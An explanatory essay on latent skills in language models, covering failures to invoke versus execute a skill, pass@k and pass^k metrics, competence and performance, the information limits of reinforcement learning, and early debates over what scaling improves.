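# Latent skills and reliable use in language models: what scaling improves

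## What does it mean for a model to have a skill it does not reliably use?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The same model can answer questions, write software and do arithmetic, but it can do any of these well on one attempt and badly on the next, or solve a problem in one wording and fail when someone rephrases it. One explanation is that models have *latent skills*, which are abilities they can show under some conditions but do not show by default. People have such skills too, but it is less clear what having one means for a model, and the answer depends partly on how developers make the model and how users get answers out of it.

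### Training and using a model

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, developers gather a large collection of text, often trillions of tokens, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. An algorithm compares the predictions with the actual tokens and adjusts the model's parameters (the millions to trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make those tokens slightly more probable. The *pretraining loss* is the average error of the predictions, calculated as the mean negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual token. *Perplexity* is the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of 10 means that the predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

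This stage produces a *base model*, which only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more exam-style questions. Developers therefore go on to *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with good replies. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), pretraining a large commercial model takes months, while fine-tuning one to a new task takes minutes to hours. In *reinforcement learning*, another common stage, the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to the score of each attempt. The score may come from a second model that imitates human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. In one popular method, the model produces several answers to the same problem,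 and the algorithm reinforces those that score better than the rest.

A model's parameters stay fixed after training, and users steer the model through the *prompt*, the text it continues. Van Duijn and colleagues note that reordering the words of a prompt can change the answer, and that a few worked examples can point a model towards the right task. The prompt often comes from a *harness*, software around the model that supplies it with tools, files, memory and instructions.

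A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The procedure adds that token to the text, and the model then computes probabilities for the next one. An unlucky draw early on can change the rest of the answer, so the same model can answer the same prompt correctly one time and incorrectly the next. A developer can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, but the answer can still change with the wording of the prompt.

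### Three kinds of failure

For example, a school that orders 47 boxes of 86 pencils has 47 × 86 = 4,042 pencils. If it hands out 1,958, it has 4,042 − 1,958 = 2,084 left. Current models seldom get a problem of this size wrong, but it is easy to follow and harder cases have the same structure.

The skill may be *absent*. For example, a model with no procedure for multiplying two-digit numbers gives plausible-looking answers, but neither hints nor repeated attempts improve them more than luck would.

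A model may also have a skill but not *invoke* it. To invoke a skill is to recognise that it applies to the task and start using it. For example, a model told to work line by line might correctly write 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, add the products to get 4,042, and subtract. Given only the question, the same model might not start this written method and instead immediately answer that about 2,100 pencils remain.

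Finally, a model may invoke the skill but *execute* it badly. It starts with the right method without any hint and writes 3,760 and 282, but it drops a carry when adding them, gets 3,942, and arrives at 1,984.

If a marker sees only the final answers, all three models score zero, but they need different remedies. The first has to learn multiplication, the second needs a cue, and the third needs practice or a way to check its work. An average score also doesn't distinguish failures to invoke a method from failures to execute it. If a model invokes the right method with probability *a* and then executes it correctly with probability *b*, its probability of success is roughly *ab*, ignoring lucky guesses. A model that invokes the method half the time and always executes it correctly scores 50%, the same as a model that always invokes it but makes a mistake half the time.

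The diagnosis also depends on how one defines the skill. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) compare cases like the model that replied "about 2,100" to a student who fails a problem in her head but solves it once she has pen and paper. They cite theoretical work showing that a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in the single pass that produces one token. Each further token gives it more computation. If the skill is multiplying, then, the model tried but had too little computation to succeed, whereas if the skill is multiplying in writing, it never started. Both descriptions are correct, so "not invoked" is ambiguous unless the skill is specified.

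A single wrong answer may not fit any of these categories. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists chance errors in generation, ambiguous wording and errors in extracting the answer among the causes of isolated failures. For example, a grading program that checks for "2084" may well reject "2,084 pencils".

### Counting successes over repeated attempts

Since one attempt says so little, researchers often run the same task many times. Three measures are in common use. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, *pass@k* the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") the chance that all *k* succeed. If a model solves a given task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, then for that task

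pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k,

and one averages over the tasks to get a score for the whole test.

Two hypothetical models both score 50% at pass@1. The steady model always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while the erratic model solves each task on about half of its attempts.

| k | Steady model, pass@k | Steady model, pass^k | Erratic model, pass@k | Erratic model, pass^k |
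|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.938 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

Given eight attempts at each task, the erratic model solves nearly every task at least once but almost none all eight times. A programmer who can test eight candidate solutions and keep the one that works should prefer this model. An airline that wants its bookings changed correctly whenever a customer asks should prefer the steady model and restrict it to the tasks it can do. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because pass@k measures whether an agent finds a solution at least once, whereas customers need consistency.

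In practice nobody knows *p*, so it has to be estimated from a finite number of runs. If a model succeeds in *c* runs out of *n*, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k by dividing the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes by the number of ways to choose *k* runs from all *n*. For pass@k, they subtract the corresponding fraction for the failures from 1. With five successes in ten runs and *k* = 2, this gives 10/45, or 0.22, for pass^2 and 0.78 for pass@2. Squaring the observed 50% success rate would give 0.25 for pass^2, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many studies for reporting only pass@1, too often from a single run.

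Real models lie between the two imaginary ones. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B twenty attempts at each of 507 business tasks. It succeeded on 51.70% of attempts (pass@1), but it solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once (pass@20) and only 10.93% all twenty times (pass^20), so on nearly four tasks in five it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

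A high pass@k does not prove that a model has a latent skill. If the tasks are yes-or-no questions, flipping a coin would produce exactly the same figures as the erratic model without any skill. Telling an irregularly used skill from luck therefore requires evidence besides the number of successes.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky addressed a version of this problem by distinguishing a speaker's *competence*, the underlying knowledge of a language, from *performance*, what the speaker actually does with it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates the distinction with people who say "I swimmed yesterday", or who lose their way in a clause such as "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked". These people know how to conjugate "swim" and how clauses nest, but limited memory and attention cause them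 to make mistakes. An English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge.

Researchers can test whether a skill is missing or merely blocked by removing the suspected obstacle and looking again. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but poor motor control could explain that, so psychologists showed them puppet shows instead. The infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they expected the objects to fall. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak English, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, so a difference from humans remained even without the obstacle. Firestone proposes testing machines in the same way, mostly with image recognition in mind.

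Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. With these definitions, the distinction between competence and performance can apply to a language model even if the model has no knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf also observe that researchers use the distinction almost entirely to discount language models' successes, and rarely ask whether a model that fails might still have the competence.

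Examples show that a model can have a skill it does not reliably use. In one study, researchers tested grammar both by asking a model which of two sentences is better and by checking directly whether it gives a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied". The direct check often gave better results, because answering the question also required the ability to judge grammar explicitly. In another case, researchers trained small networks to add numbers on a clock face. The networks demonstrably formed a general method for doing so, but they still gave wrong answers because answers memorised earlier in training interfered with it until a later phase of training removed them.

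However, almost any model might succeed if the conditions were ideal enough, so an account of latent skill has to specify which conditions count.

### Would the model succeed if it tried?

The most careful answer comes from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They adapt an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do something just when she would do it if she tried. Roughly, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across different instances of X, it succeeds at X whenever doing X is what best explains its output. They identify the model with its parameters and architecture, so the background conditions include the prompt and the procedure for drawing tokens.

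Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for "trying", which here does not imply a will. If a model that outputs 57 when asked for 23 + 34 is trying to add, its output should change when 23 is changed to 24, but not when "+" is replaced with "plus". If the prompt were instead "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", the answer would still be correct, but it would stay at 57 if the numbers changed, so adding is a poor explanation of it. An evaluator should discard such outputs and count successes among the rest. The same requirement excludes the coin, whose answers do not depend on the questions.

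This analysis fits the earlier division of failures well. Trying corresponds to invocation, and success given that the model tries corresponds to execution. Harding and Sharadin sort some familiar methods the same way. They suggest that worked examples in a prompt make a model more likely to try the intended task, while a request to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed without changing whether it tries. They would thus count the hasty pencil answer as a failed try at the sum. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models less likely to try to produce hate speech but mostly leaves the ability intact.

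It also has a surprising implication for the erratic model, which scores 50%. If the model fails half the time because it does not invoke the skill, those failures are not counted, and it has the ability in full. But if it always tries to use the skill and still fails half the time, it may not have the ability at all.

The definition requires only *some* set of suitable conditions, so it matters which conditions count as suitable. A prompt that contains the answer is not a problem, because copying is not trying. But if a prompt sets out the whole method of long multiplication and the model follows it, the output changes with the numbers and survives rewording, so multiplication passes the test for a latent skill. By that standard, a model that follows instructions well already has every skill that anyone could explain to it in writing, which seems far too generous. It is better to ask how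 much the conditions contribute, though this makes having a skill a matter of degree. A page of instructions supplies nearly all of the method for multiplying, whereas "Work it out line by line" supplies none of it. *Elicitation* is the use of prompting, tools, sampling or light training to bring out a model's best performance. Harding and Sharadin suggest a similar approach to fine-tuning. Strictly, fine-tuning produces a new model, but if a very small amount of it brings out an ability, the original model probably had that ability already, and the amount required could measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

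Some disputes about suitability are about what the skill includes. Millière and Rathkopf describe one over puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE; what does MNO become?" Language models did well on these puzzles but worse when other researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Whether the models should be given that tool for the test depends on whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy, which further testing of the models can't settle.

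Harding and Sharadin give no number for how often a model must succeed to count as having a capability. They say the threshold depends on the capability; for hate speech, a single occurrence may be of concern. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, sets two thresholds. Below the lower one, success is practically impossible, and above the higher one, which the paper leaves as a free choice, the model solves the task reliably. Many of the cases of interest here fall in between. Any success rate also has to be compared with the rate expected from guessing. A random guess at a four-digit number has a 1 in 9,000 chance of being right, so a model that gets the pencil problem right one time in twenty is almost certainly doing some multiplication. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing is right about half the time, the model would have to score far above 50%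 to show skill.

The definition also gets one case wrong, as Harding and Sharadin more or less concede. Suppose that training worked so well that no prompt could ever get a model to try to produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the ability was gone. Harding and Sharadin can add that some route to the behaviour must be practically open to the model. This addition seems essential for latent skills, since a skill that nothing can invoke is, for any practical purpose, absent.

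*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival account, which treats a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, rather than something a model either has or lacks. Fragility is measured by finding how the chance of breaking rises with the force of the blow, not by hitting many glasses in many ways and averaging the breakages. To measure arithmetic similarly, an evaluator would vary the number of digits and steps and plot the chance of success against them. The evaluator must also specify what is being tested, because a model with a calculator is a different object from the model alone, just as a glass in a padded box is a different object from the glass. I would call this account the better guide to measurement of the two, except that a curve of success against difficulty still mixes failures to invoke a skill with failures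 to execute it.

Voudouris and colleagues separate capabilities from *propensities*, which vary with incentives rather than difficulty. But a model that misses its cue in the pencil problem does not lack an incentive, so prompt wording needs its own axis. Voudouris and colleagues allow for further axes of this kind.

### Fluency

One more distinction matters, because it affects how all these failures look to a reader. *Fluency* is the production of well-formed, natural text, whether or not its content is right. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, separate *formal* linguistic competence, the command of a language's rules and patterns, from *functional* competence, the ability to use language to do things in the world. The latter draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as it develops, and social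 understanding. (Their "competence" is not Chomsky's, as they point out themselves; either kind can show up well or badly in performance.)

Mahowald and colleagues base this division on evidence from the human brain. The areas that respond when people read or hear sentences do not respond when the same people do arithmetic or follow a logical argument. Some patients who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still play chess and do arithmetic. Because language and thought are separable in people, Mahowald and colleagues warn against assuming that something good at language must also be good at thought, or that something bad at thought must be a bad model of language.

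"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" describes the models of its day as close to human level in formal competence, at least in English, but inconsistent in functional competence. GPT-3, released in 2020, could add two-digit numbers but was poor at three-digit ones. Those assessments are now out of date, and the evidence that human brains process language and thought separately never implied that a machine must do the same. The distinction between formal and functional competence has held up better. One of the paper's examples is the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics". Models were sensitive to its form but, when told that the syntax was better, had trouble inferring that the semantics was better too.

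Fluency makes a language model's failures harder to diagnose. A pupil who cannot multiply tends to hesitate or write something garbled, which is a fairly good clue to the problem. A language model can wrongly report that 1,984 pencils remain in the same confident, grammatical sentence it would use for the correct answer, 2,084. A reader can't tell from the wording whether the model lacked the method, didn't use it, or used it but dropped a carry.

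## Why might using a skill be harder to learn than the skill itself?

A model that has a method but doesn't use it is the oddest of these cases, since a pupil who can do long multiplication normally uses it on a graded test. The usual explanation starts with pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting what a writer wrote next, whether or not the writer was any good.

### Predicting writers of every ability

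A large collection of text contains correct solutions, so a model has to learn the skills behind them to predict the text well. For example, reliably predicting the next line of a long multiplication requires multiplying. But the same collection also contains wrong homework answers, hasty guesses on forums and false claims stated confidently, and the model has to predict those too.

Suppose that when problems like the pencil problem appear in the training text, the writer works them out line by line 30% of the time and guesses the other 70%. If the model gives the written method a probability of *q*, its average loss on that choice is −0.3 log2 q − 0.7 log2(1 − q) bits. This is lowest, at 0.88 bits, when q = 0.3. A model that started the written method 95% of the time would have an average loss of 3.05 bits, over three times as much, even if its multiplication were perfect. Training therefore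 pushes the model towards using the method as often as the writers did. A better model will estimate the 30% more accurately, but the training objective doesn't move it towards 100%.

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, created a small version of this situation. They trained transformers from scratch to find the parity of a string of 50 bits, which is roughly whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. Some training examples gave only the answer, while others kept a running tally of the bits first. Neural networks easily learn to keep the tally, but learning to find the parity directly is extremely hard for them. When a quarter of the examples showed the tally, the models learned it, used it on a quarter of their attempts, and guessed on the rest. Their accuracy was therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or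 62.5%. When the researchers always took the most probable token, the models gave only short answers and did no better than chance, even after nearly 13 million training examples. A brief round of reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy to 100%.

This is a very clear case of a latent skill, though that is because the researchers put both the skill and its rare use into the data. Real text also has cues about what kind of writer to expect, and much of the argument depends on how well those cues identify the writer.

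### Food at the end of the maze

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made an early form of the argument in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), an unfinished draft about GPT-3 and similar models. The post opens with a warning that its author no longer fully endorses all of it, but its main point about testing doesn't depend on the parts that are out of date.

An experimenter testing whether a mouse can solve a maze puts food at the far end, which gives the mouse a reason to use whatever ability it has. A prompt gives a base model no such reason. According to nostalgebraist, much of language modelling is working out "which capabilities you're not supposed to reveal right now", even to the point of reproducing the current writer's mistakes. The closest equivalent to food is a training signal. A researcher can train the model on labelled examples of the task, or build it into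 an agent that learns from rewards, so that training draws on any skill that helps. nostalgebraist calls this "ecological evaluation".

The evidence that prompting missed some of GPT-3's ability was a comparison with BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller. On most of the tasks in the original GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 with 10 to 100 solved examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large after fine-tuning. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts brought out, or a 500-fold increase in size had barely improved performance. In the post, nostalgebraist first wrote that nobody knew which was true, then corrected this in an addendum citing a method from March 2021. That method tunes the prompt by training, and it made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. This favours the view that ordinary prompts had not brought out all that GPT models could do. It doesn't settle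 the question for GPT-3, because nostalgebraist knew of no such results for very large models, and BERT-Large had generally learned from more examples than GPT-3 saw.

Prompting underestimates a model's ability when the model fails to identify the task it is being given. It can also overestimate how much ability grows with size, because larger models are better at identifying the task. Suppose a small model recognises a translation task 40% of the time and a large one recognises it 90% of the time, and each translates correctly in 80% of the cases it recognises. Their scores are 32% and 72%. Someone who reads only the scores will conclude that the large model translates more than twice as well, although the two are equally good translators.

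### What GPT-3's prompts brought out

Translation was one of the tasks where this happened. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that the examples in GPT-3's prompt mostly helped it locate a task it had already learned, whereas the standard account was that it learned the task from the examples. A handful of sentence pairs isn't enough to learn French from. They compared prompts for translating French into English, including a very plain one that consisted of the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, with the French phrase after the first. The scores below are for a version of GPT-3 that they took to have 13 billion parameters. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100.

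| Prompt | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of the original GPT-3 paper | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

With the original prompt, ten examples raised the score by about half. With the plain prompt, they added nothing, and it scored higher without examples than the original did with ten. A single example lowered the plain prompt's score because, as the output showed, the model treated the example and the new phrase as parts of one continuous story. Reynolds and McDonell tested only this task in detail, for lack of money and time, but they saw similar gains from rewording on many of the tasks where GPT-3 had scored worst without examples.

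The pseudonymous writer janus then examined the failures. In many of them, the model had produced an empty line, repeated the French phrase, or written a different French phrase. An average score does not distinguish these failures from bad translations. janus suspected that without examples in the prompt, the model attempted the task less often but translated about as accurately when it did. nostalgebraist reports that a further experiment seemed to support this. In the terms used here, the examples improved invocation but not execution.

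janus also gave GPT-3 lists of five integers to sort. It succeeded 28% of the time from a plain description of the task, 50% with ten worked examples, and 76% when the prompt imitated Python code and its documentation. The last prompt had no examples and said nothing more about how to sort. A random ordering of five different numbers is right once in 120 tries, so even the worst of these results shows some skill, and the gap between 28% and 76% came entirely from presentation.

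All this is dated, because GPT-3 was a base model, without the further training that current models receive. As early as 2021, janus noted that OpenAI's first instruction-trained models carried out one-line requests fairly reliably, while the base models responded chaotically. So further training can fix the crudest failures to invoke a skill, such as responding to a request to translate French by writing more French. How hard it is to fix subtler failures depends on how much a model can learn from each attempt.

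### How much one attempt can teach

Pretraining corrects the model at every token, whereas in the plainest form of reinforcement learning a whole attempt, which may run to tens of thousands of tokens, earns a single mark, pass or fail. Information theory limits what such a mark can convey. If the model passes with probability *p*, one mark carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) bits,

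where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. The limit is low when *p* is near 0 or 1, because an outcome that one could have predicted tells one little.

If the model uses a skill successfully once in 1,000 attempts, the first term is 0.001 × 9.97, or about 0.0100, and the second is 0.999 × 0.00144, or about 0.0014. The sum is 0.011 bits. If it succeeds once in 20 attempts, the sum is 0.29 bits, 25 times as much.

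| Success rate | Bits per attempt, at most | Attempts per bit, at least | Chance that 16 attempts include both a pass and a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 88 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 12 | 15% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.29 | 3.5 | 56% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 99 in 100 | 0.081 | 12 | 15% |

The last column matters for methods that compare several attempts at the same problem. If all sixteen attempts fail, there is nothing to compare. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, that happens in more than 98% of batches.

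If a text demonstrates the right first step, and the model had given that step a probability of 1 in 1,000, the correction carries log2 1,000, or about 10 bits. That is nearly 900 times the information the model gets from an average attempt of its own. But text only supplies this correction where the writer included the step, and it makes the model less likely to take the step where the writer left it out. Reinforcement learning gives feedback on what works, but far less than pretraining gives on what writers do.

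The table is also symmetrical, so a model that succeeds 99 times in 100 learns as little per attempt as one that succeeds once in 100. A footnote in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests this could be an obstacle to reaching the success rates above 99% that many practical uses require.

When a model rarely uses a skill successfully, the remedy is to start from a better base model. If a larger model, or one pretrained for longer, succeeds once in 20 attempts where a smaller one managed once in 1,000, each attempt at reinforcement learning can teach it 25 times as much, even though both models would score poorly when tested on single attempts. *The Coverage Principle* (Block and colleagues, 2025) offers some theoretical support. It defines *coverage* as the probability that a pretrained model places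 on high-quality responses. It proves that next-token prediction implicitly improves coverage, and that coverage is necessary and sufficient for success in later training or in sampling many answers and keeping the best. Developers can also raise a near-zero starting rate in other ways. Before reinforcement learning begins, *SkillFactory* (Sprague, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses fine-tuning to give models a rough version of skills such as checking an answer or backtracking.

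### Does the shortage of information make reinforcement learning inefficient?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning makes poor use of computing power. He used charts OpenAI had published for its early reasoning models, o1 and o3, which write out their working at length before they answer. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using 100 times as much computing power to let a model write for longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. Combining this with estimates of how writing for longer compares with more pretraining, Ord estimated that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a 1,000,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. He thought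 the early gains had required little computing power only because developers had started from almost none.

Ord linked these results to the shortage of information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the information available at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens for reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, and perhaps less than 1 bit per 1,000,000 tokens on long agentic tasks. The essay describes these figures as upper limits, since a model may not absorb all the information available. Much of what it could absorb from the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is also of little use.

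In the online discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, a reader whom Ord addresses as Jacob pointed out that a constant disadvantage in learning per unit of computing can't explain why reinforcement learning has a shallower slope than pretraining. If reinforcement learning always taught a model a ten-thousandth as much per unit of computing as pretraining, it would start further behind but gain just as much from each tenfold increase in computing. Ord agreed that the theory was not quite the right shape to explain the data. Part of the shallower slope might come from attempts getting longer during training. In the training of DeepSeek-R1, the average attempt grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total computing grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the computing allows only 10 times the attempts. That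 would halve the slope. Ord's figures put the slope for reinforcement learning at a third of the slope for pretraining, though Jacob guessed that the true disadvantage was smaller.

The data are also limited. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and that Ord was estimating slopes from a few points. In another team's experiments, at a much smaller scale, an improved training recipe had more than twice the slope of a standard one. The 10,000 figure is therefore a rough description of two early models and is unlikely to hold generally.

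A more basic objection is that bits are the wrong thing to count. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, notes that reinforcement learning on language models works much faster than the calculation suggests. It often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in hundreds or thousands of training steps, and sometimes brings strong gains in ten steps. The post proposes that nearly all the information in pretraining is irrelevant to success, whereas the one bit from a finished attempt is entirely about success. One observation in support is that training a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it provides far more bits from the same text.

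This seems right. A model that already has a skill needs very little information to start using it. Picking one routine out of a thousand takes about ten bits, whereas learning long multiplication from nothing takes far more. Using a skill is therefore hard to learn in pretraining because the objective doesn't reward it, and hard to learn in reinforcement learning only while successes are too rare to reinforce. According to the blog post, developers now address the second limit by adding a stage of *mid-training*, in which the model does more next-token prediction on text that resembles the behaviour they want, so that it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

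Ten bits is little information, but it covers only one skill in one kind of task, and a developer may have to supply as much again for many others. Ord suspects that the main drawback of reinforcement learning is its narrowness. Pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had singled out, while reinforcement learning mainly improves the tasks that developers choose to train on. If that is correct, a model could learn to use its skills reliably in competition mathematics and still fail to use them when other tasks need them.

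### Pretraining also teaches when to use a skill

Pretraining text shows people choosing which skill to use, although the argument so far has treated that choice as something pretraining leaves out. A textbook solution begins by integrating by parts because the problem calls for it. A model that predicts this opening line has to recognise the same features of the problem that the writer did, and its loss falls when it does. Competent people choose suitable methods in a great many worked solutions, repair manuals and legal opinions, so a model can learn from these texts how to choose a method as well as how to carry it out.

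The parity experiment supports this side too. Tsilivis and colleagues found that pretraining alone was enough when more than about a third of the examples showed the running tally. The models then used the tally every time if the most probable token was always chosen. The threshold is a third rather than a half because a short answer is a single digit, which matches the first digit of the tally half the time. After writing that digit, a model continues with the tally if examples with the tally (a share *p* of the data) outnumber short ones that begin the same way (a share of (1 − p)/2), which happens when *p* exceeds 1/3. So a model can use a skill by default even if many training examples don't show it, as long as the skill is more common than any one alternative at the point where the model has to choose.

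Context can also select which behavior a model produces. Reynolds and McDonell describe a base model as continuing a prompt in any of the ways a plausible writer might, so a good prompt rules out unwanted continuations. In one of their prompts, a masterful French translator was about to translate the phrase flawlessly. This prompt scored 32.9 with no examples, against 18.7 for the original wording. The model had evidently learned what sort of text follows such an introduction.

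A narrower version of the original argument still holds and is important. Pretraining teaches a model which skill a competent writer would use, but it doesn't teach the model to write as a competent writer when the context doesn't show how competent the writer is. It also teaches little about choices that people seldom write down. For example, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that a model can't learn agentic work (long tasks carried out in many steps) at a useful rate from ordinary internet text, because the text contains too few examples of it.

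### One hidden skill or many shallow routines?

The other objection is that no hidden skill exists. The blogger nostalgebraist, whose point about prompting did much to support the idea of hidden skills, didn't believe in them. After reading tens of thousands of samples from these models, nostalgebraist reported seeing "no single, stable trove of skills", only stretches of success and failure at imitating many different people.

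The post illustrates the problem with a student who gets half the questions wrong on a maths test. The student may know only half the techniques, or know them all and tire halfway through. Because people fail in these ways, a teacher can learn something from the score. Nostalgebraist thinks language models fail in stranger ways. They miss questions at random, or get "find X" right and "solve for X" wrong, or repeat a mistake because they predict that a student who had made it once would probably make it again.

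In reply to janus, nostalgebraist suspected that GPT-3 had no general sorting procedure, only compressed memories of programming tutorials that print a short list before and after sorting it. If so, a prompt that looks like a tutorial does better because it is closer to those memories, and its 76% accuracy doesn't reveal a sorting skill that plain English failed to invoke. janus allowed that the prompts might be triggering different strategies and agreed that GPT-3 showed no central store of skills, but expected this to change as models grew.

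If one skill lies behind many prompts, training a model to use it in one setting should help in others, and a little training should improve reliability a lot. If the model instead has many routines, each tied to its own kind of context, making it reliable means building something that wasn't there before. The two accounts also predict different failures. A single skill that the model sometimes fails to invoke should work about equally well whenever the model attempts the task, whatever the prompt. Translation seems to have behaved this way. For sorting, janus's percentages don't show whether this is true, because they don't separate the lists that GPT-3 sorted badly from the ones it never tried to sort.

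## What does more pretraining improve?

janus expected GPT-3's scattered routines to come together as models grew. In 2021 most people who used these models agreed that larger ones wrote better text, but they disagreed about what had improved. On one account, scale mostly makes existing abilities steadier and easier to reach, so a small model already has rough versions of most of the skills a large one shows. On the other, scale adds abilities that smaller models lack, and no prompt could bring them out of the smaller model.

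### Scale as noise removal

nostalgebraist took the first view in the same 2021 draft that compared tests to food in a maze. Scaling, nostalgebraist wrote, mostly serves to "de-noise" abilities that are already evident in small models. The smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had a good command of syntax and style but blundered often. Larger models went longer between blunders, though the blunders were just as bad when they came. In one sample, GPT-3 reproduced an encyclopedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film almost word for word, then invented a plot in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up in the hospital wing, and finished with a cheerful film review. nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 would do this sort of thing a little less often.

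The theoretical argument for this view starts from the shape of the loss, which is −log2 *p* for a token the model gave probability *p*. Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss by 1 bit, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by only 0.17 bits. Because the loss is convex, a given gain in probability lowers it most where the model predicts worst. nostalgebraist inferred that a growing model improves its weakest areas first, so it should become passable at everything as early as it can and then improve gradually everywhere.

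This argument leaves out how often each kind of text occurs. If a skill matters for one token in a million, saving one bit on each of those tokens lowers the average loss by a millionth of a bit. Saving 0.17 bits on one token in a hundred lowers it 1,700 times as much. Some skills may also require a model to develop substantial internal circuitry before they lower the loss at all. Convexity is a reason to expect models to spread their abilities widely, but it doesn't imply that a small model has a little of every skill.

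nostalgebraist's empirical argument was a test on American presidents. OpenAI researchers had reported that models with about 100 million parameters answered "George Washington" whichever president the question asked for, and that only models with about 3 billion could tell the first president from the second. nostalgebraist thought this understated the small models' abilities and wrote a different prompt, a list of presidents from Washington to Trump with their dates in office. nostalgebraist ran each model once on the whole list and recorded the probability it gave to the first token of each new name.

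The small GPT-2 models seldom put much probability on the right name, and their first guess was often wrong. But the right name was often among their ten most probable guesses. A test that counted only first guesses would have missed this knowledge and made a gradual improvement in the right name's rank look as if the models had suddenly learned the order of presidents.

The test shows that small models knew something about the presidents, but some of that may have been the presidents' names, with little idea of who followed whom. A model that knew the names of all 44 men but nothing about their order would still rank the right one in its top ten 23% of the time by chance. Its chances would be better towards the end of the list, where most of the names have already appeared. Shared first names would also improve its chances. nostalgebraist never finished this part of the draft, and expected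 the results to depend on the prompt.

### The scaling hypothesis

The best-known statement of the other account is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which the pseudonymous writer Gwern published a year earlier, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. That model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. The hypothesis is that intelligence comes from simple networks and simple learning algorithms applied to varied data at a large enough scale, without a special design for each ability. Gwern had expected the returns from scaling to be shrinking once models reached about 100 billion parameters, but they weren't. GPT-2 had learned common tasks such as summarising, and Gwern thought GPT-3 had also learned to follow directions and pick up new tasks from a few examples.

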